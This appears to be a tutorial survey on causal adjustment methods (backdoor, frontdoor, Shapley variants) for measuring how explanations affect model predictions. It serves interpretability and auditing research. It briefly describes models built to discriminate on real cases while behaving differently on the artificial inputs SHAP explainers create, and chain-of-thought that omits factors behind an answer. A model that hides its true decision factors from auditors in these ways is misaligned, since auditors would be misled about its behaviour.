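# Causal methods for measuring how much an explanation affects a model's prediction

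## Explanations, effects and the two adjustment formulas

An explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is an account of what drove it. It may point to a part of the input, a concept the input expresses, or reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Causal methods measure an explanation by its effect, which is how much the model's output would change if that part, concept or reasoning were different. Sometimes researchers can make the change themselves and observe the output. When they cannot, they use recorded cases and correct for the other ways those cases differ. The two standard corrections are backdoor adjustment and frontdoor adjustment. Both come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) presents them together, using crop yields and smoking as examples.

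### Three kinds of explanation

An explainer is a method that picks out the part of an input behind a prediction. In a well-known example, an image classifier that has to tell huskies from wolves can come to rely on the snow behind the animal, and the explanation of a "wolf" prediction is then a patch of background. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) describes the same problem with sea turtles. Most photographs of sea turtles include blue sea, so a model trained on them will probably learn to use the colour, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell.

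A concept is something a text expresses, regardless of the wording. "The waiter forgot us twice" and "forty minutes for a menu" both express bad service. A restaurant owner who asks why a model classified a review as negative would accept "it complains about the service" as an explanation. Because no fixed set of words expresses a concept, removing one from a text is harder than removing a patch of snow from an image.

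Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. Suppose a user asks whether the 14:10 train will get them to a 14:40 appointment on time. The model writes that the journey takes 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 14:35, leaving five minutes. It then answers yes, seemingly because of these steps.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it reports what determined the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who held that an explanation can have either property without the other and that faithfulness comes in degrees. A model can get an answer wrong and report its bad reasoning accurately, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. It can also give a convincing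 explanation that leaves out the factors behind its prediction. Written reasoning is prone to the second problem because it reads like a derivation. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which such text left out factors that had affected the final answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately.

A reader's impression therefore cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, and nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Most involve changing something, such as the input or the model's weights. One common test, described in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), is to remove the words that an explainer picked out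 and record how far the model's confidence falls. The ERASER benchmark, a test collection for language models, instead has the model predict from those words alone. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits ERASER with laying the groundwork for judging explanations by systematic intervention. A harsher test scrambles the model's internal weights and rejects any explainer whose output stays the same, because that output could not have been describing the model.

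An explanation can affect the output without being fully faithful. The reasoning about the train might influence the answer but leave out something else that also influenced it, such as a remark in the question that the user would like to hear yes. A large effect is evidence that the explanation matters to the prediction, but not that it is complete.

### Setting a variable and observing it

The treatment, usually written X, is what changes, and the outcome, Y, is where researchers look for a difference. Here the treatment is the explanation (snow or no snow, complaint or no complaint) and the outcome is the model's output.

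P(y | x) is the probability of the output y among cases in which X happens to be x. P(y | do(x)), short for P(Y = y | do(X = x)), is the probability of y if someone set X to x in every case. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that the extra notation is needed because ordinary probability can express that symptoms and diseases go together, but not even that symptoms do not cause diseases. A common summary of an effect is the average outcome under one setting of X minus the average outcome under another, E(Y | do(x₁)) − E(Y | do(x₀)). When the outcome is either 0 or 1, this is a difference between two probabilities.

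In Pearl's account, a mechanism produces each variable from its direct causes and some independent randomness. The operator sets X to x by replacing the mechanism that normally produces X with the constant x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. A randomised experiment does this physically, since a coin toss replaces whatever used to determine the treatment.

A causal graph is a drawing of these mechanisms. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. The strongest assumptions lie in the arrows that are missing, because a missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct influence on another. Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023), in *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, list three basic ways in which a third variable can stand between a treatment and an outcome:

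- A confounder causes both of them (X ← Z → Y), and makes them vary together even if X has no effect on Y.
- A mediator lies on the way from one to the other (X → Z → Y) and carries some or all of the effect.
- A collider is an effect of both (X → Z ← Y). It creates no link between them unless an analyst compares cases with equal values of Z, and then it creates a false one.

Pearl's opening example of confounding, taken from the statistician William Cochran, concerns farmers who fumigate their soil against eelworms. The farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves, and their choice depends on how bad the worms were last year, which also affects this year's crop. Comparing fumigated and untreated plots therefore mixes the effect of the fumigant with the effect of the worms, and a larger sample does not separate them.

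Analysts distinguish the quantity they want, such as P(y | do(x)), from its identification and its estimation. Identification concerns whether unlimited data would be enough to determine the quantity. Pearl's test is that any two causal models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same data must also give the same value for the quantity. The test fails if X affects Y directly and a hidden variable also affects both, because the hidden variable could account for any portion of the association, so two models can produce the same data and still imply different effects. In a linear model, the effect can still be identified with an instrumental variable, which shifts X and has no other connection with Y. Estimation concerns how to compute the quantity from a finite sample, and even a good estimator can't make up for a failure of identification.

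### Backdoor adjustment

An analyst who suspects that Z confounds X and Y can use backdoor adjustment, which means comparing cases with the same value of Z, then averaging the comparisons over all values of Z.

The backdoor criterion determines which variables will do for Z. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A backdoor path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X, so that it enters X from behind. Such paths carry association without carrying any effect of X. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if

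1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, that is, something X affects directly or through other variables; and
2. Z blocks every backdoor path from X to Y.

Z blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there, such as the confounder in the middle of X ← Z → Y. A path that runs through a collider is also blocked as long as Z contains neither that collider nor anything the collider affects. Adjusting for a variable can therefore open a path as well as close one. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), a set that meets the criterion blocks the spurious paths, leaves the paths that carry the effect undisturbed, and opens no new spurious paths.

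If Z satisfies the criterion, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

where Σ_z means a sum over all values of Z. The derivation takes three steps. Splitting the left side by the values of Z gives Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). Because X does not affect Z, setting X leaves the distribution of Z as it was, and P(z | do(x)) is simply P(z). And because Z blocks every backdoor path, any association between X and Y that remains among cases with equal Z is the effect of X, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). Everything on the right side is now something an analyst can count.

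A program reads restaurant reviews and classifies each one as negative or not. An analyst has a set of reviews with their classifications and wants to know how much a complaint about the service affects the classification. Let T = 1 if the review mentions bad service and C = 1 if it mentions bad food. Diners who had a bad meal are more likely to complain about the service, so C raises the chance of T. C also affects the classification directly. Half of the reviews mention bad food, and 80 per cent of those also mention bad service, compared with 20 per cent of the rest.

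| Bad food (C) | Bad service (T) | Share of reviews | Probability of a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| no | yes | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| yes | no | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.9 |

Among reviews that complain about the service, four in five also complain about the food, so the probability of a negative verdict is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Among reviews that do not complain about the service, the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The raw difference is large, at 0.56.

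Backdoor adjustment uses the same four probabilities and weights them by how common food complaints are in the whole pile:

P(negative | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

P(negative | do(T = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

The adjusted effect is 0.20, a little over a third of the raw difference. The table shows the same figure, since a service complaint adds 0.2 to the probability of a negative verdict whether or not the food was bad. The other 0.36 comes from food complaints, which are 60 percentage points more common in reviews with a service complaint and add 0.6 to the probability of a negative verdict (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The raw and adjusted calculations differ only in their weights. The raw one uses P(c | t), the mix of food complaints among reviews with that value of T, and the adjusted one uses P(c).

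An analyst can block a backdoor path without adjusting for the common cause itself. Suppose an unrecorded bad evening led the diner to write both complaints. The backdoor path then runs from T back to the evening, then to C and then to the verdict. Adjusting for C still blocks it, provided the evening has no other route to the verdict. *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment* (Xu and Gretton, 2022) gives a medical example in which a patient's hidden predisposition causes symptoms and the doctor chooses a treatment based on those symptoms. Adjusting for the symptoms is then enough.

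With two yes-or-no variables, the estimate can be calculated by counting cases. With long texts or images, no two cases share the same Z, so analysts instead fit a regression g(x, z) that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the adjustment variables. They then set the treatment to x in every recorded case, keep each case's own z, and average the predictions. Xu and Gretton use neural networks for g. The formula is the same, but the estimate also depends on how well g fits.

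### Frontdoor adjustment

Backdoor adjustment doesn't work when nobody has measured the confounder or another variable that blocks its path. Pearl gives the example of smoking and lung cancer, where some once argued that an unmeasured genotype causes both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Even if it does, doctors can measure the tar that smoking leaves in the lungs. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, an analyst can use the tar measurements to recover the effect of smoking without knowing the genotype.

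Write X for the treatment, M for the mediator (tar) and U for the hidden confounder. The frontdoor criterion has three conditions:

1. M carries the whole effect, so that every chain of arrows from X to Y passes through M.
2. Nothing confounds X and M: no open backdoor path leads from X to M.
3. X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y, so that comparing cases with equal X removes all confounding between mediator and outcome.

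Under these conditions an analyst can learn two smaller effects and chain them. Condition 2 makes the effect of X on M readable straight from the data, as P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). Condition 3 makes X a valid adjustment variable for the effect of M on Y, so the backdoor formula applies to that link with X in the role of Z:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The mark on x′ shows that the sum runs over all treatment values, whatever value the analyst is setting. Condition 1 permits the chaining, since setting X does nothing to Y beyond what it does through M. Together they give the frontdoor formula:

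P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

Pearl also derives it from the graph directly, and that route shows where the hidden variable goes. The graph implies that the four variables have the joint probability P(u) P(x | u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u). Setting X deletes the factor P(x | u), which leaves

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u)

The inner sum still contains U. To remove it, we write P(u) as Σ_x′ P(u | x′) P(x′). U is independent of M given X, so P(u | x′) equals P(u | x′, m). Y is independent of X given M and U, so P(y | m, u) equals P(y | x′, m, u). Summing the product of these two over u gives P(y | x′, m), which does not contain U.

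The following figures are invented for easy arithmetic. Half of the people smoke. Ninety per cent of the smokers and ten per cent of the non-smokers have tar in their lungs.

| Smokes (X) | Tar (M) | Share of people | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| yes | yes | 0.45 | 0.8 |

Smokers have cancer with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and non-smokers with probability 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22. The raw difference is 0.56, exactly as with the reviews. For the frontdoor estimate the analyst starts with the effect of tar, averaged over smokers and non-smokers in their overall proportions:

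P(cancer | do(M = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

P(cancer | do(M = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40

Weighting these by how often each treatment leads to tar gives the effect of smoking:

P(cancer | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58

P(cancer | do(X = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.42

The effect of smoking on cancer is 0.16, which equals the product of the two links, since smoking raises the chance of tar by 0.8 and tar raises the chance of cancer by 0.2. Pearl notes that for linear models the frontdoor formula always reduces to a product of two regression coefficients.

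In the table, the cancer rate is 0.4 higher among smokers than among non-smokers with the same level of tar. Condition 1 rules out any direct harm from smoking, so the analyst must attribute the whole gap to the hidden genotype. A sceptic who thinks smoke also does damage in other ways would count the 0.4 as part of the effect, and nothing in the table is inconsistent with that view.

Condition 1 is therefore the main concern. In *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, Wu and Robeva (2026) prove that if any route from X to Y bypasses the mediator, the formula gives a wrong answer for some data consistent with the graph. In their proof, X affects Y only through the bypass, and the mediator is unconnected to either. The formula then returns P(y) for every value of x, which implies zero effect even though the real effect can be large. Wu and Robeva also show that the formula still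 holds in some graphs that violate condition 2, condition 3 or both.

The frontdoor formula also breaks an old rule of experimental statistics, never to adjust for something the treatment affects. Pearl answers that the formula uses the mediator in two stages, and agrees that an ordinary one-stage adjustment for it would be a mistake. Chau, Ton and colleagues (2021), in *BAYESIMP*, write both adjustment formulas as averages of P(y | x, z) with different weights. Backdoor adjustment fixes the treatment x at the value of interest and draws z from its overall distribution. Frontdoor adjustment draws x from its overall distribution and z from its distribution given the treatment value of interest.

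### Which correction is right

An analyst with only the numbers could apply either formula to either table. Each table has a treatment, an outcome and a third variable associated with both, and each shows a raw difference of 0.56. Each table also fits at least three causal graphs, and the right answer depends on which graph is correct.

| Role of the third variable | Correct calculation | Effect, review figures | Effect, smoking figures |
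|---|---|---|---|
| It causes treatment and outcome; nothing hidden | Backdoor adjustment | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| It carries the whole effect; a hidden cause affects treatment and outcome | Frontdoor adjustment | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| It carries part of the effect; nothing hidden | None: the raw difference | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Collecting more reviews or more patients would only give more precise estimates of the entries in the original tables, and those entries are the same in all three rows. Telling the rows apart requires knowing how the data arose. In the last row, the raw difference is the total effect, and adjusting for the third variable would leave only the direct part of it.

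D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) generated four teaching datasets to make the same point in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*. Each has 100 points, with a treatment X, an outcome Y and a measured variable Z. In all four, the regression of Y on X has a slope of 1, the correlation between X and Z is 0.7, and scatter plots of X against Y do not reveal the different causal structures. In the first dataset, Z is a collider and the true effect is 1, so adjusting for Z wrongly reduces the estimate to 0.55. In the second, Z is a confounder, and adjusting for it correctly reduces the estimate to 0.50. In the third, Z is a mediator, and adjusting for it changes the estimate from the total effect of 1 to the direct effect of 0. In the fourth, one hidden variable causes X and Z, and another causes Y and Z. Z is therefore a collider on a closed backdoor path, and adjusting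 for it opens the path and moves the estimate from the correct value of 1 to 0.88.

Knowing the order of events helps. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues adjusted only for values of Z from before the treatment, the estimates were correct for the collider, the confounder and the mediator. The estimate for the fourth dataset was still wrong, at 0.88, because Z was a collider even though it preceded the treatment. The researchers add that several statisticians think this pattern is rare in practice in its pure form.

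No statistical test could replace the graph. A confounder can't be defined simply as a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome, because, as Pearl points out, any mediator also fits that description. He concludes from such cases that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. A larger sample tends to reduce uncertainty about an ordinary statistical quantity, but it does not reduce the error caused by a wrong arrow in the graph. An experiment can check an arrow, and a few assumptions have consequences that data could refute. Analysts have to defend the other assumptions using their knowledge of the system.

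### Overlap

Even when the graph is right, both formulas also require overlap, also called positivity. They contain the term P(y | x, z), the probability of outcome y among cases with a given treatment and a given value of the other variable, which is undefined if no such cases exist. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues describe overlap as everyone having some chance of receiving each level of the treatment. Pearl builds it into his definition of identifiability, which covers only distributions where every combination of values has a positive probability.

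For backdoor adjustment, overlap means that each treatment value being compared must occur with every value of the adjustment variables. Suppose that every review with a food complaint also complained about the service. The table's row for bad food and good service would then be empty. Calculating P(negative | do(T = 0)) requires the probability of "negative" in that row, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The effect of a service complaint could therefore lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.55, and collecting more reviews with the same pattern would not narrow the range.

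Frontdoor adjustment needs every treatment value to occur with every value that the mediator can take. *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data* (2021) adds this to the criterion as an explicit condition, P(x, z) > 0, where x is the treatment and z is the mediator. The method therefore relies on cases in which the mediator doesn't follow the treatment, such as smokers without tar. If all smokers had tar and no non-smokers did, nobody could separate the effect of tar from the effect of whatever makes people smoke. The formula would need the cancer rates of smokers without tar and of non-smokers with it, and there would be no such people. With the other cancer rates as in the example, the effect could then be anything from −0.2 to 0.8.

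Rare combinations are a harder problem to notice than missing ones. Among 1,000 people in the smoking example, about 50 smoke and have no tar. If 99 per cent of smokers had tar, there would be only about five such people, and the estimate would depend heavily on their outcomes. Regression makes the problem even harder to notice because it predicts outcomes for combinations that never occurred by extending the pattern from those that did. Xu and Gretton's proof that their estimates converge to the true effect therefore assumes, in the discrete case, that every pairing of treatment and adjustment variable has a nonzero probability.

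## Whether setting a model's inputs needs any adjustment

The farmers and smokers in the earlier examples chose their own treatments, so analysts had to correct for the reasons behind those choices. A model is easier to experiment on, because anyone who can run it can enter any inputs and observe the output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that such an experiment needs no further correction for hidden common causes, even when the inputs are strongly correlated. Their argument applies only to the model's output, not to the real events the model predicts, and much of the later dispute is about that limit.

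### Features of the world and inputs to the model

For a program that estimates a person's income from age, education and sex, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the person's true features from the values entered into the program. The two normally agree, but only the entered values cause the output. A person's age and sex may affect their education, but changing the age field changes neither the person's actual age nor the education field.

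Let S be the set of inputs that an analyst fixes, x_S the chosen values and X_R the remaining inputs. If f is the model, then

E(Y | do(X_S = x_S)) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right side averages over the natural joint distribution of the remaining inputs. To compute this marginal average, the analyst sets the inputs in S to the chosen values in every recorded case, keeps the other inputs, runs the model and averages the outputs. A conditional average, E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], uses only the cases in which the inputs in S already had those values. For a marginal average with age fixed at 70, the analyst enters 70 for everyone in the data, whatever their education. For a conditional average, the analyst uses only actual 70-year-olds, whose education may differ from everyone else's. Marginal averaging removes any association between age and education but keeps any association between education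 and sex, since those two values still come from the same person.

The marginal average is the backdoor formula with the remaining inputs as the adjustment variables. These inputs meet both conditions of the backdoor criterion. Overwriting one field changes no other field, so no remaining input is a descendant of a fixed one. Only the inputs directly affect the output, so every backdoor path passes through a remaining input, and adjusting for that input blocks the path. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with an unobserved common cause behind three inputs. When an analyst sets one input, adjusting for the other two blocks the backdoor paths through the common cause, so the analyst doesn't need to measure it. The analyst also doesn't need to estimate P(y | x, z) from data, because running the model gives its value.

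Suppose the review program from the earlier example has only two inputs, a box for bad service and a box for bad food. An analyst runs the program with the service box ticked in every review, then with it cleared in every review, leaving the food box as it was. The average output differs by 0.20 between the two runs, which matches the adjusted estimate, whereas conditional averaging gives the raw difference of 0.56. Running the program on every altered review implicitly carries out the adjustment.

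Data scientists were plotting this average before anyone in the field interpreted it causally. Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. It shows the marginal average of a model's output for each value of one input. *Causality Learning* (2020) writes this average as ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C, where x_C stands for the other inputs. Zhao and Hastie recognised this as Pearl's adjustment formula, and Janzing and colleagues credit the main ideas of their own argument to Zhao and Hastie, to Friedman, and to Datta, Sen and Zick.

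According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), Zhao and Hastie showed that a partial dependence plot estimates a feature's causal effect on the real outcome if the other features satisfy the backdoor criterion. That condition holds by construction for the model's output, but it is a substantial assumption for the real outcome. For example, a plot of predicted income against education shows how the model's prediction depends on the education field. It shows how schooling affects earnings only if the model fits well and the other features include the confounders and exclude anything that schooling affects, such as occupation. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) adds that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, in which all other features keep the values they had before the change. A plot of the total effect also needs a model of how the features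 affect one another, which the analyst must assume or learn from data.

### Shapley values and two equal inputs

Partial dependence describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. To explain a single prediction, many explainers use Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here they divide the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time, in some order, and recording how far each one moves the expected output. An input's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders:

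φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not include j, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

The scores depend on how the analyst computes v(S). Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP software made the method popular in 2017, defined v(S) as the conditional average. Because that is hard to estimate, their software approximated it with the marginal average, which they justified by assuming that the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is itself the right quantity. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

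Their example is a model with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the second input doesn't affect the output. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are always equal.

| Known inputs | v(S), conditional averaging | v(S), marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | x₂, which equals x₁ | 1/2 |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

Under conditional averaging, revealing x₂ first moves the expected output from 1/2 to x₁, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. Revealing x₂ second changes nothing. Its score is therefore ½(x₁ − ½) = x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both inputs are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. x₁, the input the model uses, gets the same score. Under marginal averaging, the unused input x₂ scores zero and x₁ receives the whole difference, x₁ − 1/2.

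The discrepancy grows with the correlation between the inputs. Rozenfeld (2024) calculates in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that, in a linear model with two standardised inputs, an input with a coefficient of zero still receives a conditional score of ρβx/2, where ρ is that correlation, β is the other input's coefficient and x is the unused input's value.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data with either three or ten correlated inputs, and smartphone measurements of human movement. They defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Marginal scores came closer to the true contributions than conditional scores did, but in a linear model marginal averaging yields exactly these contributions, apart from sampling error. The experiments show how much conditional scores can differ from these contributions,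 but they would not persuade someone who thinks an input deserves credit for what it reveals about other inputs.

### Combinations that never occur

To compute the marginal scores in that example, the analyst has to evaluate the model at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a combination absent from the data. This is harmless when f is a known formula, but a trained model's output can be almost anything there because its training data included no such cases. In Rozenfeld's example, a model takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, and marginal averaging can produce licensed drivers under 16. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model whose third input is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from the data almost always breaks that rule, which is another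 instance of the overlap problem.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested marginal and conditional scores on artificial data with a known explanation. Each of 10,000 cases had 20 inputs. In a normal case, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. One case in a hundred was an outlier, in which the first five inputs followed the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier correctly, and the right explanation of an outlier was its first five inputs. Marginal scores failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of explanations when there was almost no noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores were wrong far less often. Marginal averaging failed because it created new outliers. If an analyst holds the seventh input near 1 and takes the others from a case built on 0, the seventh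 input becomes the anomaly, which raises its score.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex input. The new model made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data, yet its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two models were similar. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others (2020), who deliberately exploited the same weakness with models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that SHAP creates.

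Of the two experiments by Frye and colleagues, the one on outlier detection is stronger evidence against marginal averaging. A zero score for sex may correctly answer the question that Janzing and colleagues ask, since overwriting the field need not change the output when other inputs already carry the information. But it is the wrong answer for an auditor who wants to know whether predictions still track sex. The outlier scores reflect anomalies that the explainer created, which don't help someone who asks why the detector flagged a case.

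Conditional averaging also has problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Exact conditional scores for d inputs require 2^d different distributions. The scores also depend on which inputs the analyst counts. In the example of two equal inputs, dropping the unused one doubles the other's score, although every prediction stays the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree if only one counted a protected attribute and its perfect stand-in separately.

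### What a feature does in the world

A user may also want to credit a feature for its effects through other features. For this reason, *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) drops the separation between features and inputs. It defines v(S) as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] and applies the intervention to the world, so changing the season also changes the temperature that the model receives. Causal Shapley values have a direct part, from the feature's own input, and an indirect part, from the resulting shift in other features. Marginal scores contain only the direct part.

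They tested the difference on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012, when the temperature was 13 °C, and 6,241 for 3 December, when it was 13.27 °C. Marginal scores explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. But temperatures around 13 °C are low for October and high for December. Causal Shapley values credited season as well as temperature, so they explained the two days differently.

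These scores require causal knowledge that marginal scores do not. In the example with two equal inputs, the unused x₂ gets a score of x₁/2 − 1/4 if the feature behind it causes the feature behind x₁, and zero if the causation runs the other way or both features have a common cause. The model and the data are identical in all three cases. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask the user for a partial causal order of the features and, where features have equal rank, whether a common cause or mutual influence explains their correlation. The effect of one feature on another is an ordinary causal effect, so estimating it again requires adjustment.

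Rozenfeld uses such causal scores to argue against conditional averaging. For two features, he gives all the credit for a shared effect to the feature that comes first causally. In the running example, x₂ then scores 0 if x₁ comes first and x₁ − 1/2 if x₂ comes first. The average of these two scores is x₁/2 − 1/4, which equals the conditional score. Conditional averaging thus behaves as if each feature caused the other, which Rozenfeld calls equating correlation with causation. The match depends on his rule for sharing credit. Under the even split that Heskes and colleagues use, the average in this example would be half as large.

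He concludes that analysts should prefer marginal averaging, and that impossible inputs are a practical problem they can often fix at least partly. His argument is strong against anyone who reads a conditional score as an effect, but weaker against Frye and colleagues, who read it as the model's dependence on the information in a feature. They show that for a model that has learned the true probabilities, conditional scores measure how well each feature predicts the label, which is a legitimate quantity but not a causal one.

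Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when an effect inside the model reveals a cause in the world. They switch a yes-or-no input from 0 to 1, leave the other inputs alone and average the change in the prediction over a dataset. A model could associate higher ice cream sales with more drownings, and this average would then be positive even though ice cream drowns nobody. Cheng and colleagues prove that the average is non-zero for the direct causes of the outcome, and only for those, under four conditions:

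- every relevant variable is among the inputs;
- no input is a consequence of the outcome;
- the model has learned the true conditional probabilities exactly;
- the independences in the data match those implied by the causal graph.

Once the direct causes are known, the other inputs add nothing to the prediction, so an exact model does not use them. If a direct cause is missing but one of its own causes or effects is among the inputs, that input takes its place, though this produces some false positives. If a missing cause has no such substitute, the model's effects can no longer be interpreted causally. Cheng and colleagues simulated data from random causal graphs and compared the true direct causes with the inputs that had non-zero effects. Agreement was close to 100 per cent when nothing was missing, but fell to between 69 and 74 per cent when six causes were missing and had no substitutes.

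High accuracy does not guarantee that the inputs with the largest effects on a model's prediction are direct causes of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance data, and both were 98.6 per cent accurate at predicting the cost of damage to a car. The six largest effects in the regression all belonged to direct causes. In the forest, the fourth and fifth largest effects belonged to the severity of the accident, which in the simulation affects the cost only through other variables.

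Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study how relevant each feature is to the real outcome rather than to a particular model's prediction. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Ignoring noise, a diabetic who ate nothing and a healthy person who ate 100 units would both have a reading of 125. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are therefore less likely to have diabetes, and ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates appear to protect against it. This false link arises because glucose is a collider, meaning that carbohydrates and diabetes both affect it.

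Martin and Haufe keep the Shapley weights but replace each step with E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]. They observe the feature being scored and intervene on the features that serve as its context. Intervening on glucose cuts the arrows into it, so breakfast no longer helps predict diabetes and scores zero. When glucose is the feature being scored, they only observe it, so its score stays positive. Intervening on it would give a score of zero, because raising someone's glucose does not cause diabetes in this example.

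A model that predicts diabetes from both measurements should lower its estimate after a big breakfast, so a negative marginal score for breakfast would describe the model correctly and be wrong only as a claim about health. The cc-Shapley scores address the medical question, but they require a known causal graph without hidden confounders. They also generally do not add up to the prediction, and they require a lot of computation because each combination of feature and context needs two fitted models.

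### Where adjustment may still be necessary

The argument of Janzing and colleagues covers an analyst who can run the model, sets one or more of its inputs and asks about its output. Several common situations fall outside it or strain it:

- The explanation is a concept. A written review has no field for "complains about the service". An analyst who compares existing reviews still has to adjust for food complaints, and one who rewrites the reviews has to make sure that only the service complaint changes.
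- The altered input is off-distribution. Deleting half the words of a sentence is an intervention on the input, but the output may change because the words mattered or because the remaining text is unlike anything in the training data. Proposals for frontdoor adjustment on graphs try to separate these two causes.
- The model produces the explanation itself. A question put to a language model affects both its written reasoning and its answer, and is therefore a common cause of the two. Comparing answers across whatever reasoning the model happened to write mixes the effect of the reasoning with the effect of the question.
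- Only logged outputs are available. An analyst who cannot run the model has to estimate effects from recorded cases, which requires a suitable adjustment set, as *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* explains. If the log omits an input, that input may be a hidden confounder. Even a complete log can fail for lack of overlap. With two inputs that are always equal, no number of records can tell the model f = x₁ from the model f = x₂, whereas a single run with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would.

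## Deleting parts of the input

The simplest experiment on an explanation is to delete it from the input and see whether the model's score for its original prediction falls, or to delete everything else and see whether the score stays about the same. Neither experiment needs adjustment, but both give the model a damaged input.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The soup was warm but the waiter forgot us twice", and an explainer picks out "forgot us twice".

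| Input | Probability of a negative verdict |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.90 |
| Explanation only | 0.85 |
| Review without the explanation | 0.30 |

The sufficiency score is the fall when only the explanation remains, here 0.05, and a good explanation keeps it low. The necessity score is the fall when the explanation goes, here 0.60, and a good explanation makes it high. If x is the input, e the explanation and f_y the probability that the model gives to its original prediction y, then

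sufficiency = f_y(x) − f_y(e)

necessity = f_y(x) − f_y(x without e)

Researchers who study graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, call sufficiency Fidelity− and necessity Fidelity+. Researchers who work on text often call necessity "comprehensiveness". *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two scores as the harmonic mean of necessity and one minus sufficiency, which is 0.74 for the example review.

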